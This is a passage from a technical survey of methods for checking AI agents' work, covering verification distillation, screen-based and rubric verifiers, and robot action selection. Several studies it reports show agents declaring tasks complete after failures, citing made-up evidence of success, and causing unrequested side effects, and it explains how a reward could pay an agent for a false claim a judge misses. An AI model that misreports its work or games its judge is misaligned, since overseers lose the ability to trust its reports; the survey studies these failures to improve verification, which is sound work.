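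### Training on the student's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues used a form of distillation to improve checking and repair. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Ordinarily, the teacher does the whole task and the student learns from the full record, so the student mostly learns to check the teacher's candidate solutions, which may contain different mistakes from its own.

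In their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), the student works until it has a complete candidate. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with the same history. It checks the candidate, repairs any errors and checks again. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the reference evaluator. The student then trains on the teacher's actions alone, with its own earlier actions serving as context. In the notation used earlier, with the first complete candidate at step $t_c$, training minimises the average over runs of

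$$-\sum_{t=t_c}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{teacher}}\mid x,h_t).$$

While collecting these runs, the researchers gave the teacher detailed instructions, which they removed before training. One instruction was to never derive a check's expected result from the code being checked. The teacher could instead get that result from a trusted tool, a separate implementation or a new input whose answer follows from the task. Another instruction was to consider, when a check failed, whether the check itself was wrong.

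The researchers compared SCVD with ordinary distillation using the same training tasks, none of which came from SWE-bench Verified. Each student trained on about 7,500 examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Terminal-Bench 2.1: untrained | Ordinary | SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: untrained | Ordinary | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
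| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

SCVD raised scores on Terminal-Bench by 9.7 to 16.9 points and beat ordinary distillation by 4.5 to 8.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, ordinary distillation lowered the scores of all three student models, with the smallest losing almost 26 points. SCVD lowered the smallest model's score by 2.2 points and raised the other two.

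It is less clear that better checking is the reason. On average, SCVD raised the accuracy of the first candidate by 5.5 points and the improvement after it by 7.2. Its advantage over ordinary distillation was about 4 points before the first complete candidate and 3 after it, so more than half came from a stage on which it did not train the student directly. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also influence earlier decisions. The gain after the first candidate could come from better detection, better repair, or both.

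A smaller experiment tested whether it matters which model produces the candidate. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on teacher continuations of candidates from four different models. It solved 33.3% of tasks when the candidates were its own and 29.2% when they were the teacher's. With candidates from two larger Qwen models it solved 31.5% and 31.8%, but those results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so they are weak evidence on whether candidates from a closely related model would work as well as its own.

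### Reporting success after looking

An agent can also read the evidence and still report the wrong result. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski tested this in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), using a live data service with several storage sites, where a change at one site takes time to reach the others. Seven models each tried eight times to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program that the agent could not influence read the file's size at the destination every three seconds for 30 seconds.

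The file failed to arrive in time in 23 of the 56 trials, and agents reported 21 of these as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting success:

- In six cases it had found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway.
- In five it had taken the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, while the destination still held zero bytes.
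- In four it had read the size of the parent folder and mistaken it for the file's.
- In five the file did arrive, but after the deadline.

It is hard to blame the agents for the late arrivals, since the original prompt did not mention a deadline. Excluding those leaves 16 false reports, including the one made without reading anything. Some of the failures began when an agent gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but did nothing.

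Deleting a file from every site produced similar results. The deletion was incomplete at the deadline in 16 of 56 trials, and agents reported 12 of those as complete, each time after a read. Even a policy of checking the service's state once, at the moment of the report, would have accepted nine of the 16 incomplete deletions.

The researchers then gave agents the exact target, condition and deadline for the copying task, and told them to keep checking until they succeeded or ran out of time. Failures fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported six of the eight failures as complete.

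Agents also overlooked evidence in the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. The comparison counts only responses made before a run became unrecoverable, so agents in failed runs had less time to respond. In 26% of failed runs, the agent used made-up evidence to claim success, usually after the run had become unrecoverable.

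As a remedy, Orzechowski and colleagues let the separate program decide when the task was finished. If the condition did not hold by the deadline, the system either waited longer or sent the agent back with the correct target. With this change, all 56 copying trials without an added delay ended with the file in place, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. It raised the cost by 5% to 17% for the two models whose charges the researchers recorded. The method works when someone can write the condition as a program in advance. Otherwise, developers may use a separate evaluator agent. The program also checks only what its condition covers. In the copying task, it checked the file's size, so a corrupted copy of the right size would have passed.

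## Checking work done on a screen

When agents copied files between storage sites, a separate program could read each file's size at the destination. Many graphical applications offer no such access. The agent clicks and types, gets a screenshot back, and has to infer from it what the application has stored. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to add a new patient in DSWin, a dental practice program. The agent reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

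### What the screen leaves out

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence lies outside the interface by varying the tools a validator could use to investigate finished runs. With access only to the interface, the validator reached a verdict on 45% of Android runs and abstained on the rest. When it could also read files and application databases, it reached a verdict on 82%. It wrongly passed the same number of failed runs, 3 of 41, in both conditions.

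Screens also change between screenshots. An agent typically takes a screenshot, reasons about it, acts, waits for a fixed time and takes the next one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A notification can appear and vanish in that time without being captured in any screenshot.

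Even when the agent did capture the screen that shows whether it succeeded, that screen may not be the last one. An agent might fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page. In one phone task that Sun and colleagues examined, the agent had to choose a park, and its final answer read well. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of the three simpler judges passed the run.

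Unwanted side effects are even harder to notice, because nobody knows in advance where to look. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a 2026 paper on business software, describes an agent that used software tools rather than a screen and created two problem records when the task called for one. The benchmark's test checked only whether a matching record existed, so it did not detect the duplicate.

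Reintjes and colleagues compared stored data before and after each run on 28 Windows workflows. With instructions written by experts, Kimi K2.5 completed 43% of the workflows correctly, but 36% of its runs ended with an unwanted change or a wrong answer reported as a success. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 79% and 11%. GPT-5.4 did no damage but completed only one workflow. Each agent attempted each workflow only once, so these results are too limited to rank the models.

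### SmartSnap: the agent gathers its own proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent responsible for finding the screens that show whether the task was done. The agent is still working in the live application, which may no longer exist by the time a judge reads the recording. To finish, the agent calls a "submit" command with a closing message and the numbers of one to three steps. Software copies those steps from the record, each with its action and the observation that followed, so the agent cannot alter the evidence it chooses. The judge receives the task, the message and the chosen steps.

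The agent's prompt contains three principles for choosing:

- **Completeness:** include every step needed to prove the result, so that the judge doesn't reject correct work.
- **Conciseness:** leave out everything else, because irrelevant material raises the risk that the judge will imagine evidence.
- **Creativity:** if no existing observation proves the result, take further actions to produce one.

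Installing a browser extension shows why the last principle matters. After the agent clicks "Add extension", the dialog closes, which is weak evidence that the extension was installed. The agent can then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

The training reward adds four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{complete}} + R_{\text{concise}}.$$

In the experiments, the agent received 0.2 points for relevant evidence and a further 0.8 for a verdict of success. It lost 1 point for badly formatted output and was also penalized for submitting too many pieces of evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, judged each submission three times, and a verdict of success required at least two passes.

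Evidence that proves failure also counts as relevant. If the task was to turn off Wi-Fi, a screen with Wi-Fi still on earns the 0.2 for relevant evidence. The judge's instructions required a verdict of failure whenever the agent admitted it had not finished, so the reward did not favour an honest report of failure. An agent that had failed could get 0.2 for admitting it, 0.2 for falsely claiming success if the judge caught the claim, and 1 if the judge missed it.

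Cai and colleagues tested the method on AndroidLab, a benchmark covering nine phone apps, with 726 training tasks and 138 test tasks. Despite the method's name, the agents read a text list of the elements on the screen, not images. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Model | Prompting only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with evidence | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
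| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 34.8 |

After training, Qwen3-8B scored 36.2%, the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 with prompting alone. It is unclear how much of this result comes from gathering evidence. The fine-tuning data with evidence came from fresh runs by two strong models, so better demonstrations may explain part of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The study also did not test a model given the same reinforcement learning without choosing evidence. However, a different model, GLM4, scored the test runs from their full records, so the agents did not get these scores just by choosing flattering evidence.

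The remaining weakness is that the agent chooses which evidence its judge receives. By the end of training, agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average, and Llama-3.1-8B had come to submit only the last screen. If an agent enters an expense twice and submits a screen showing only one of the entries, the evidence is genuine but the judge cannot detect the duplicate. The judge was also instructed to assume that anything not shown had not happened, which guards against missing steps but leads it to overlook extra ones.

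In *StateAct* (2026), the final check starts with the task instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or reasons for finishing. It has to find the requested file or database itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

### The Universal Verifier

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also don't let the agent choose the evidence. Their Universal Verifier uses the full record of a web task, including every screenshot. In one of their examples, the agent has to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, leaving on November 24 and returning on November 27, or report that there are no such flights.

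The system first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, based only on the task. In early versions, the same model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to write criteria that the run already met. The AirAsia rubric gave 2 points for running the right search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed in both directions, and 4 for reporting the seat price, a criterion that applied only if there were flights.

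A model then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion, so a seat map from the middle of a run can still be included even if dozens of pages follow it. The system extracts what is visible in the selected screenshots and determines which conditions hold. Here flights existed, so the price counted. The system scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the screenshots, because a plausible claim in the text may be made up if nothing on screen supports it. Where the text and screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence.

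The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i},$$

where $A$ contains only the criteria that apply. The AirAsia agent earned 2, 7 and 1, or 10 out of 13. This is 0.77, just short of the 0.8 that the researchers count as a good process. Without any flights, full marks on the first two criteria would have made it 9 out of 9.

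The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It differs from the process score mainly when something on the website stops the agent from finishing. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login and the agent has no password. It can get a full process score even though the outcome is a failure. A single score would either penalize the agent for the login requirement or credit it with a purchase it didn't make.

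Badly written rubrics caused many early errors. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, which the task hadn't asked for, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

A rubric can't list everything that might go wrong, so a further pass checks for actions with lasting effects that the user did not request. In one run, the task was to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in a shopping cart. Such an action lowers the process score according to how serious it is, and almost always makes the outcome a failure. But the pass uses only recorded actions and screenshots, so it would miss a changed database field that no page displays. Comparing the stored data before and after, as Reintjes and colleagues did, can catch such changes,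 but someone has to write the comparison for each task.

### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their system with the validators from two earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They measured how well each one agreed with human labels using Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In-house experts labelled 140 runs and outside annotators labelled another 106, all from one small agent, Fara-7B. Each table cell gives the result for the in-house set first.

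| Validator | Model | Kappa | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

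Much of the fall in false acceptances comes from the newer model. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its false acceptance rate on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, but also made it reject many more successful runs. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors than this upgraded version. On the outside set, it accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones.

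The researchers developed their system on the in-house set, so the results there are probably too favorable. The outside annotators judged each run twice, before and after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict, and the table uses the later labels. With the earlier labels, kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The claim that the system agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on labels that its verdicts had influenced.

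Some of the annotators' changes were surely right. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one on the results page. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the system's verdict. The system's false acceptance rate was low on both sets of labels (5% on the earlier set), but the system rejected 62% of the runs that annotators had first called successes. That trade-off may be acceptable for choosing training examples, because multimodal models tend to approve failed runs, which is known as agreement bias.

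### Render, look and revise

A web page's code can run without errors and still produce a menu that covers the text. Agents can check for this with a render-and-inspect loop, in which they write the code, render the page in a browser, look at a screenshot, and revise. The same loop suits charts, since a plotting script can finish normally but draw overlapping labels.

In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with this loop. Software took three screenshots of each page, one after loading and two more at one-second intervals, to capture movement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, scored the page and wrote comments, and the coding model revised its work. Any invalid screenshot set the reward to zero, so the model wasn't rewarded for plausible-looking code that didn't render.

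Revisions sometimes made a page worse even when the comments were good. The researchers first penalised such revisions, which led the model to revise less often. They then accepted a revision only if it beat the best score so far, and otherwise sampled another, up to ten times.

On 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, where Gemini-2.5-Pro scores pages from 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-7B improved as follows:

| Training | Score |
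|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| Plus zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.84 |
| Plus accepting only improvements | 27.88 |

GPT-4o scored 33.25 without this training. Five people also compared pages from the trained and original models on 100 tasks. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks and the original model's on 20.

Most of the gain came from training, not from looking at the finished page. The trained model still scored 25.44 when it revised its code without screenshots or a critic, and each request took 18 seconds instead of 123.

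Timed screenshots don't show what happens when a user presses a button. On a benchmark that runs unit tests on web pages, training with only the visual reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate from 65% to 63.25%, although it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 57.5% to 61.75%. An evaluator that operates the page in a browser, like one Anthropic has built, can test the button.

### Judging every step or only the end

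Checking only the final screenshot takes the least computation, but it misses many failures. In tests by Sun and colleagues across three environments, a model given only that screenshot accepted 15% to 28% of failed runs as successful. Their own validator, using the same model, accepted 5% to 14%. Part of the difference arises because the validator abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and the comparison counts abstentions as rejections.

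More thorough checking takes more computation. The Universal Verifier made about 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots. On recorded runs from a benchmark called OSReward, Sun and colleagues' validator used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. It was right on 87.2% of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% in a single call. On the hard cases they were almost level, at 70.4% and 69.7% respectively. When only a recording is available, using a stronger judge may work as well as having a weaker one keep looking. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces the computation by checking in stages. Its validator starts with the final screen, turns to the history if that screen is unclear, and inspects the machine only if the screenshots are inconclusive.

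All these methods judge a run after it has finished. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested judging coding agents during the run. At every step, the agent proposed several actions and a validator chose one. With three proposals per step, the agent solved 76.2% of tasks, up from 75.5%, and the average run shortened from 46.4 steps to 38.2, but the total cost was 2.16 times as high. With five proposals, the agent solved 76.0% and the cost was 2.32 times as high.

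Step-by-step judgments have a clearer use in training. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that a reward given only at the end cannot credit the useful steps in a failed run or penalise detours in a successful one.

Checks can also stop a mistake before it takes effect, and a small model can be enough to do this. Su and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to watch the screen while a larger agent works. If a dialog appears while the agent is reasoning, the software interrupts it and supplies the new screen. If the button the agent is about to press has disappeared, the software cancels the action. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks. On 100 desktop tasks, the success rate was about the same (68.0% against 66.3%), but time spent on anything other than reasoning fell by a third. The small model checks only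 whether an action still fits the screen, so it would not have caught the wrong insurance number. Checking the form before the agent saved it might have caught the error, whereas a judge at the end can only report that the record needs repair.

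## Checking robot actions before and after execution

An office worker can correct a wrong insurance number, but a robot that knocks over a row of dominoes has to rebuild it, and a collision may damage the arm. Some robot systems therefore check actions before carrying them out. They propose several actions or plans, score each one, and execute the best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{i=1,\dots,n} V(x, h_t, a^{(i)}), \qquad a^{(i)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t).$$

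Nothing has happened yet when the validator computes these scores, so it has to judge a prediction instead of an observation.

### Imagining a plan before executing it

Eze and Crick (2026) tried this in *Verify2Act* on a low-cost robot arm that moved coloured blocks. Given a camera image and an instruction, GPT-4o, an older vision-language model from OpenAI, proposed three plans. Each step of a plan was a phrase such as "pick and place red block to the left of blue block".

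A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene changes, then predicted the result of each step in turn. It predicted numerical features for patches of the image instead of generating a picture. In a simulated test, predicting a plan this way took 0.08 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for a model that generated pictures.

A second network, the critic, scored the predictions. It dropped a plan if any predicted state did not follow plausibly from the one before, or if the prediction was too uncertain. For the remaining plans, it estimated the probability that the last predicted state satisfied the instruction. A plan's score was a weighted average of the two parts:

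$$C = \alpha\, s_{\text{goal}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The robot executed the best plan if its score was at least 0.5. Otherwise, GPT-4o revised its proposals up to twice. If no plan had reached 0.5 after that, the robot executed the best one anyway.

In one case, the instruction was to put the red block to the left of the blue block. GPT-4o's first plan moved the red block, but the world model did not predict that it would end up on the left. The critic rejected that plan and accepted the second.

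The researchers trained the world model and critic entirely in a simulated copy of the workspace. During real runs, software located the blocks in the camera image and redrew the scene in the simulator's style, so both networks received the kind of image they had trained on.

The experiment compared four methods on six tasks, with ten attempts per task. All four methods used GPT-4o and the same routines for grasping and placing. The figures are percentages of attempts.

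| Method | Succeeded | Failed with a wrong plan | Failed in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3 | 6.7 | 43.3 |
| With a model that generates pictures | 46.7 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| With an earlier feature-based model | 61.7 | 5.0 | 33.3 |
| Verify2Act | 83.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

(The published figures for GPT-4o alone add up to 103%, so one of them must be off by two attempts.)

Better plans can account for at most about 7 points of Verify2Act's 30-point lead over GPT-4o alone, because GPT-4o already had a correct plan in 93.3% of attempts. The rest of the lead came from fewer dropped or misplaced blocks, although every method used the same grasping routines. The difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or conditions may have differed between runs, but the study did not test either explanation.

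A separate test measured how well the models rank plans without executing them. The researchers simulated every valid plan for 42 real scenes to find out which ones worked, then had the models rank them. Verify2Act put a correct plan first in 97.6% of scenes, compared with 71.4% for the earlier feature-based model and about 6% for guessing. With the raw camera image instead of the redrawn scene, the two models' figures were 71.4% and 23.8%. So the world model predicts which plans will work, at least for blocks on a table.

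Checking took time. A planning call lasted 24 seconds instead of 3.4, and the average attempt 109 seconds instead of 81.

### Choosing the next movement

The same method works on much shorter actions. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) applied it to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The system sampled a few movements from OpenVLA, fitted a normal distribution to them and drew more candidates from it. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters then picked one. This model had been trained on 20 million pairs of movements, labelled by which was closer to the movement in a recorded demonstration.

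On four real tasks unlike those in the training data, selecting among scored candidate actions raised the success rate from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials per method. V-GPS, an older learned scorer, did slightly worse than no selection, both on these tasks and in simulation. Scoring 16 candidates took about 650 milliseconds, which is slow for a robot that has to react to contact.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the error of the best candidate kept falling as they drew more samples. For OpenVLA, it fell by 59.3% at 10,000 samples. This assumed a perfect validator that always picked the movement closest to the demonstration.

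Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, describe VERITAS, a system that checks robot actions without a trained validator. A vision-language model marks 5 to 10 points in the first camera image that the robot's hand should pass through. The vision-language-action model then proposes five short sequences of movements at a time. Software calculates where each would take the hand in the image, and the robot executes the sequence that stays closest to the marked path. The path stays fixed for the whole task, so each comparison takes less than a millisecond.

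VERITAS raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 points on real robots. The gains were largest on tasks that the unaided model found hard, such as stacking blocks. Zhang and Shah suggest that the model's proposals vary more when it is uncertain, which gives a wider range to choose from. Success rates stopped improving beyond eight proposals.

The marked path consists of positions in a flat image, without depth, so a hand some way in front of the object may match the path as well as a hand that has reached the object. If someone moves the object partway through, the path still leads to the old position.

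It is also unclear whether VERITAS improves on RoboMonkey. In a simulated comparison using single movements, RoboMonkey helped on all four tasks, while VERITAS helped on some and hurt on others. Zhang and Shah attribute VERITAS's mixed results to the use of single movements, since the method is meant for sequences.

Training the original models on successful runs collected with VERITAS raised success in simulation by 9.7 points, without any selection at run time. On real robots, the runs were about as useful for training as the same number of human demonstrations. Each test had only 20 trials, though, so one reported difference, 70% against 65%, is a single trial.

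### How false acceptances limit selection

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the validator still has to pick it out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the result. Suppose each candidate is right with probability $p$, and the validator passes right candidates with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A candidate is then both right and passed with probability $a = \tau p$, and passed at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system picks at random among the passed candidates, and counts as failing when none passes, its chance of success is

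$$S_n = \underbrace{\frac{a}{s}}_{\text{a passed candidate is right}} \times \underbrace{\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr)}_{\text{at least one passes}}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches $a/s$. This ceiling is the pass reliability from the terminal experiments.

For an invented example, let 30% of a robot's proposals be right and let the validator pass 90% of those. The table gives percentages.

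| Number of candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | 30 | 66 | 83 | 97 | 100 |
| Success if the validator passes 20% of wrong ones | 27 | 52 | 61 | 66 | 66 |
| Success if it passes 10% of wrong ones | 27 | 57 | 69 | 78 | 79 |

Sampling more than ten candidates gains almost nothing, whereas halving the false acceptances gains 13 points. In a simulated test where Verify2Act planned nut assembly in a cluttered scene, only 61.8% of the plans its critic accepted succeeded, though some of the rest may have failed in execution. As long as that share stays the same, generating more proposals cannot make an accepted plan more likely to work. Even so, the system completed 58% of these episodes, compared with 17% for GPT-4o alone.

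RoboMonkey and VERITAS choose the candidate with the highest score instead of picking at random. The highest success rate they can reach is therefore the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the average.

The formula also assumes that the candidates for a task are independent and equally likely to be right. That likelihood varies a lot between tasks. In Iyengar's mathematics example, Llama-3-8B solved 27% of problems per attempt on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them, but they solved 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a robot that can't grasp a certain object will propose one bad grasp after another.

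False acceptances matter even more when a wrong action does damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined programming problems where the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one. For almost all the models tested, the best number of attempts was zero. With the same penalty and reward, the example above with the weaker validator and unlimited candidates would have an expected value of 0.66 − 10 × 0.34, or about −2.7, so the robot should stay still. Acting would be worthwhile only if more than 91% of the candidates that passed the validator were right.

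### Thirteen ways to control a robot

After the robot moves, the agent can look at the actual result. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RUIBench* with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra. The 30 simulated tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, playing Simon Says and inserting a graphics card.

The researchers varied the interface through which the agent controlled the robot. An action could set joint angles, move the hand by a chosen distance, move it in steps of fixed size, send it to an exact position, send it to a point in the camera image, or carry out a whole operation such as picking something up. For each kind of action, the agent either issued one action per reply or wrote a program that combined actions. This gave 12 interfaces, and a thirteenth let the agent choose freely. All 13 used the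 same cameras and the same tools for finding objects.

Each reply took 8 seconds of simulated time, during which the robot held still and everything else kept moving. A run ended only when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A hidden reference evaluator then determined whether the agent had succeeded.

Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45.3% to 80.7% depending on the interface, and Codex's from 64.0% to 80.7%, with 150 runs per interface. Using programs raised Claude Code's average from 64.0% to 75.0%, but Codex's only from 70.1% to 72.8%. Claude Code's programs contained 3.3 actions on average, and 54% of them observed the scene after acting, while Codex's programs were typically a single line.

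Another experiment separated the benefit of combining actions from the benefit of observing between actions. Claude Code used three of the interfaces in three ways, with 90 runs each.

| How the agent acted | Success | Median replies | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 57.8% | 29 | 27 of 38 |
| Several actions, with results only at the end | 65.6% | 16.5 | 24 of 31 |
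| A program that could also look and branch | 75.6% | 14 | 19 of 22 |

Sequences of actions did better than single actions, even though the agent got feedback less often. Each reply from the model takes time and can introduce a mistake, so checking after every small movement can do more harm than good. Having a program check the scene without waiting for the model added another 10 points.

Results also varied by type of task, though each group had only 18 runs. On tasks that involved copying an example, sequences raised success from 33.3% to 66.7%, and programs added no further improvement. Looking between actions helped more with finding hidden objects and reacting to events. Tasks that required precise contact gained from neither. In one of them, folding a T-shirt, a 2 cm error covered only about eight pixels in the main camera image, so looking more often would not have helped much.

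Bai and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 300 recorded runs per interface, which raised its average success from 1.9% to 27.3%. Scripts produced most of these runs, and about half of the scripted runs contained deliberate errors followed by recoveries. The faulty actions stayed in the history, but the model did not train on them, so it could learn the corrections without learning the errors. The study did not test training without the deliberate errors. Programs lowered this model's average success from 29.6% to 25.1%.

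On real robots, programs lost their advantage. The researchers ran five of the tasks on a physical arm, 650 times in all.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one action per reply | 66.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Code, programs | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| Codex, one action per reply | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Codex, programs | 73.3% | 56.0% |

The real robot's grasps slipped, and its two cameras sometimes gave positions for the same object that differed by up to 1.5 cm. A program written in advance handles such errors badly unless it checks for them. In one run, Claude Code moved the hand one action at a time and took 27 replies to build a row of dominoes, which all fell as intended. When it wrote programs for the same layout, it finished after 5 replies, but the chain broke at the first domino.

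Programs can include the missing checks. When a block house collapsed during one of Claude Code's runs, its program rebuilt it. Codex succeeded at Simon Says on all five real layouts with programs that tracked the moving target, which is hard when each observation requires a reply from the model. On the real robot, the differences between programs and single actions are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that programs are worse.

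### Claiming success after a failure

When the agents failed in simulation, they usually reported success. Claude Code declared the task complete at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Because most runs succeeded, only 26.0% of Claude Code's success claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

These rates are not comparable with the terminal agents' error detection rate of 61%, which covers only the first round of checks. Here, when the agent noticed and repaired an error, the run succeeded and was not counted, so the failed runs contain mostly errors that it missed or could not fix.

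Bai and colleagues then tested whether the agents could have known that their false claims were false. They gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction and the last camera images that the agent had received before its claim. This judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's.

Codex runs on the same model as the judge, so neither a lack of ability nor a lack of evidence can explain most of its false claims. Unlike Codex, the judge received only the final images and a direct question about them. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation before finishing, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims this way. Both agents still had recent images, because the software returned new ones after every reply that moved an arm.

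Some agents noticed the problem and declared the task complete anyway. In a domino task, Codex reported that "one blue domino fell during handling" but ended the run as a success. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex had described the scene accurately but misjudged what counted as success.

If the judge's rates held for all of Claude Code's claims, about 90% of the claims the judge passed would be true, up from 74%. The rates probably would not hold, because they cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out one task that neither agent solved and six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. The judge rejected many true completions of those six.

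Judges did worse in broader tests. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, most of them recorded on real robots, and had 13 models judge whether each succeeded. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. By the same measure, the judge in RUIBench scored about 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's, but it was a newer model working with simulated images and tasks chosen because it could judge them.

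The models in FailBench did well when they could judge success by whether an object had visibly moved. When success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole, they did little better than guessing, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. They also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the image to the part that showed the outcome helped, but it improved the best model by only about 2 points.

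### Checking single actions

Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement, using the robot's own sensors and cameras. The checks agreed with human labels 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements. In one version, the agent received a report of any failure, and in another, the software also retried the action. They ran each version 60 times.

| Checks | Success | Failed runs | Of these, ended in a claim of success |
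|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16 | 14 |
| Report failures | 73.3% | 16 | 13 |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 20 | 15 |

Neither version raised the success rate. The last row shows four fewer successes, which could be due to chance. The share of failed runs that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but only because the last version had more failures, and the number of false claims hardly changed. Retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 cases, probably because the software repeated an action without removing the cause of the failure.

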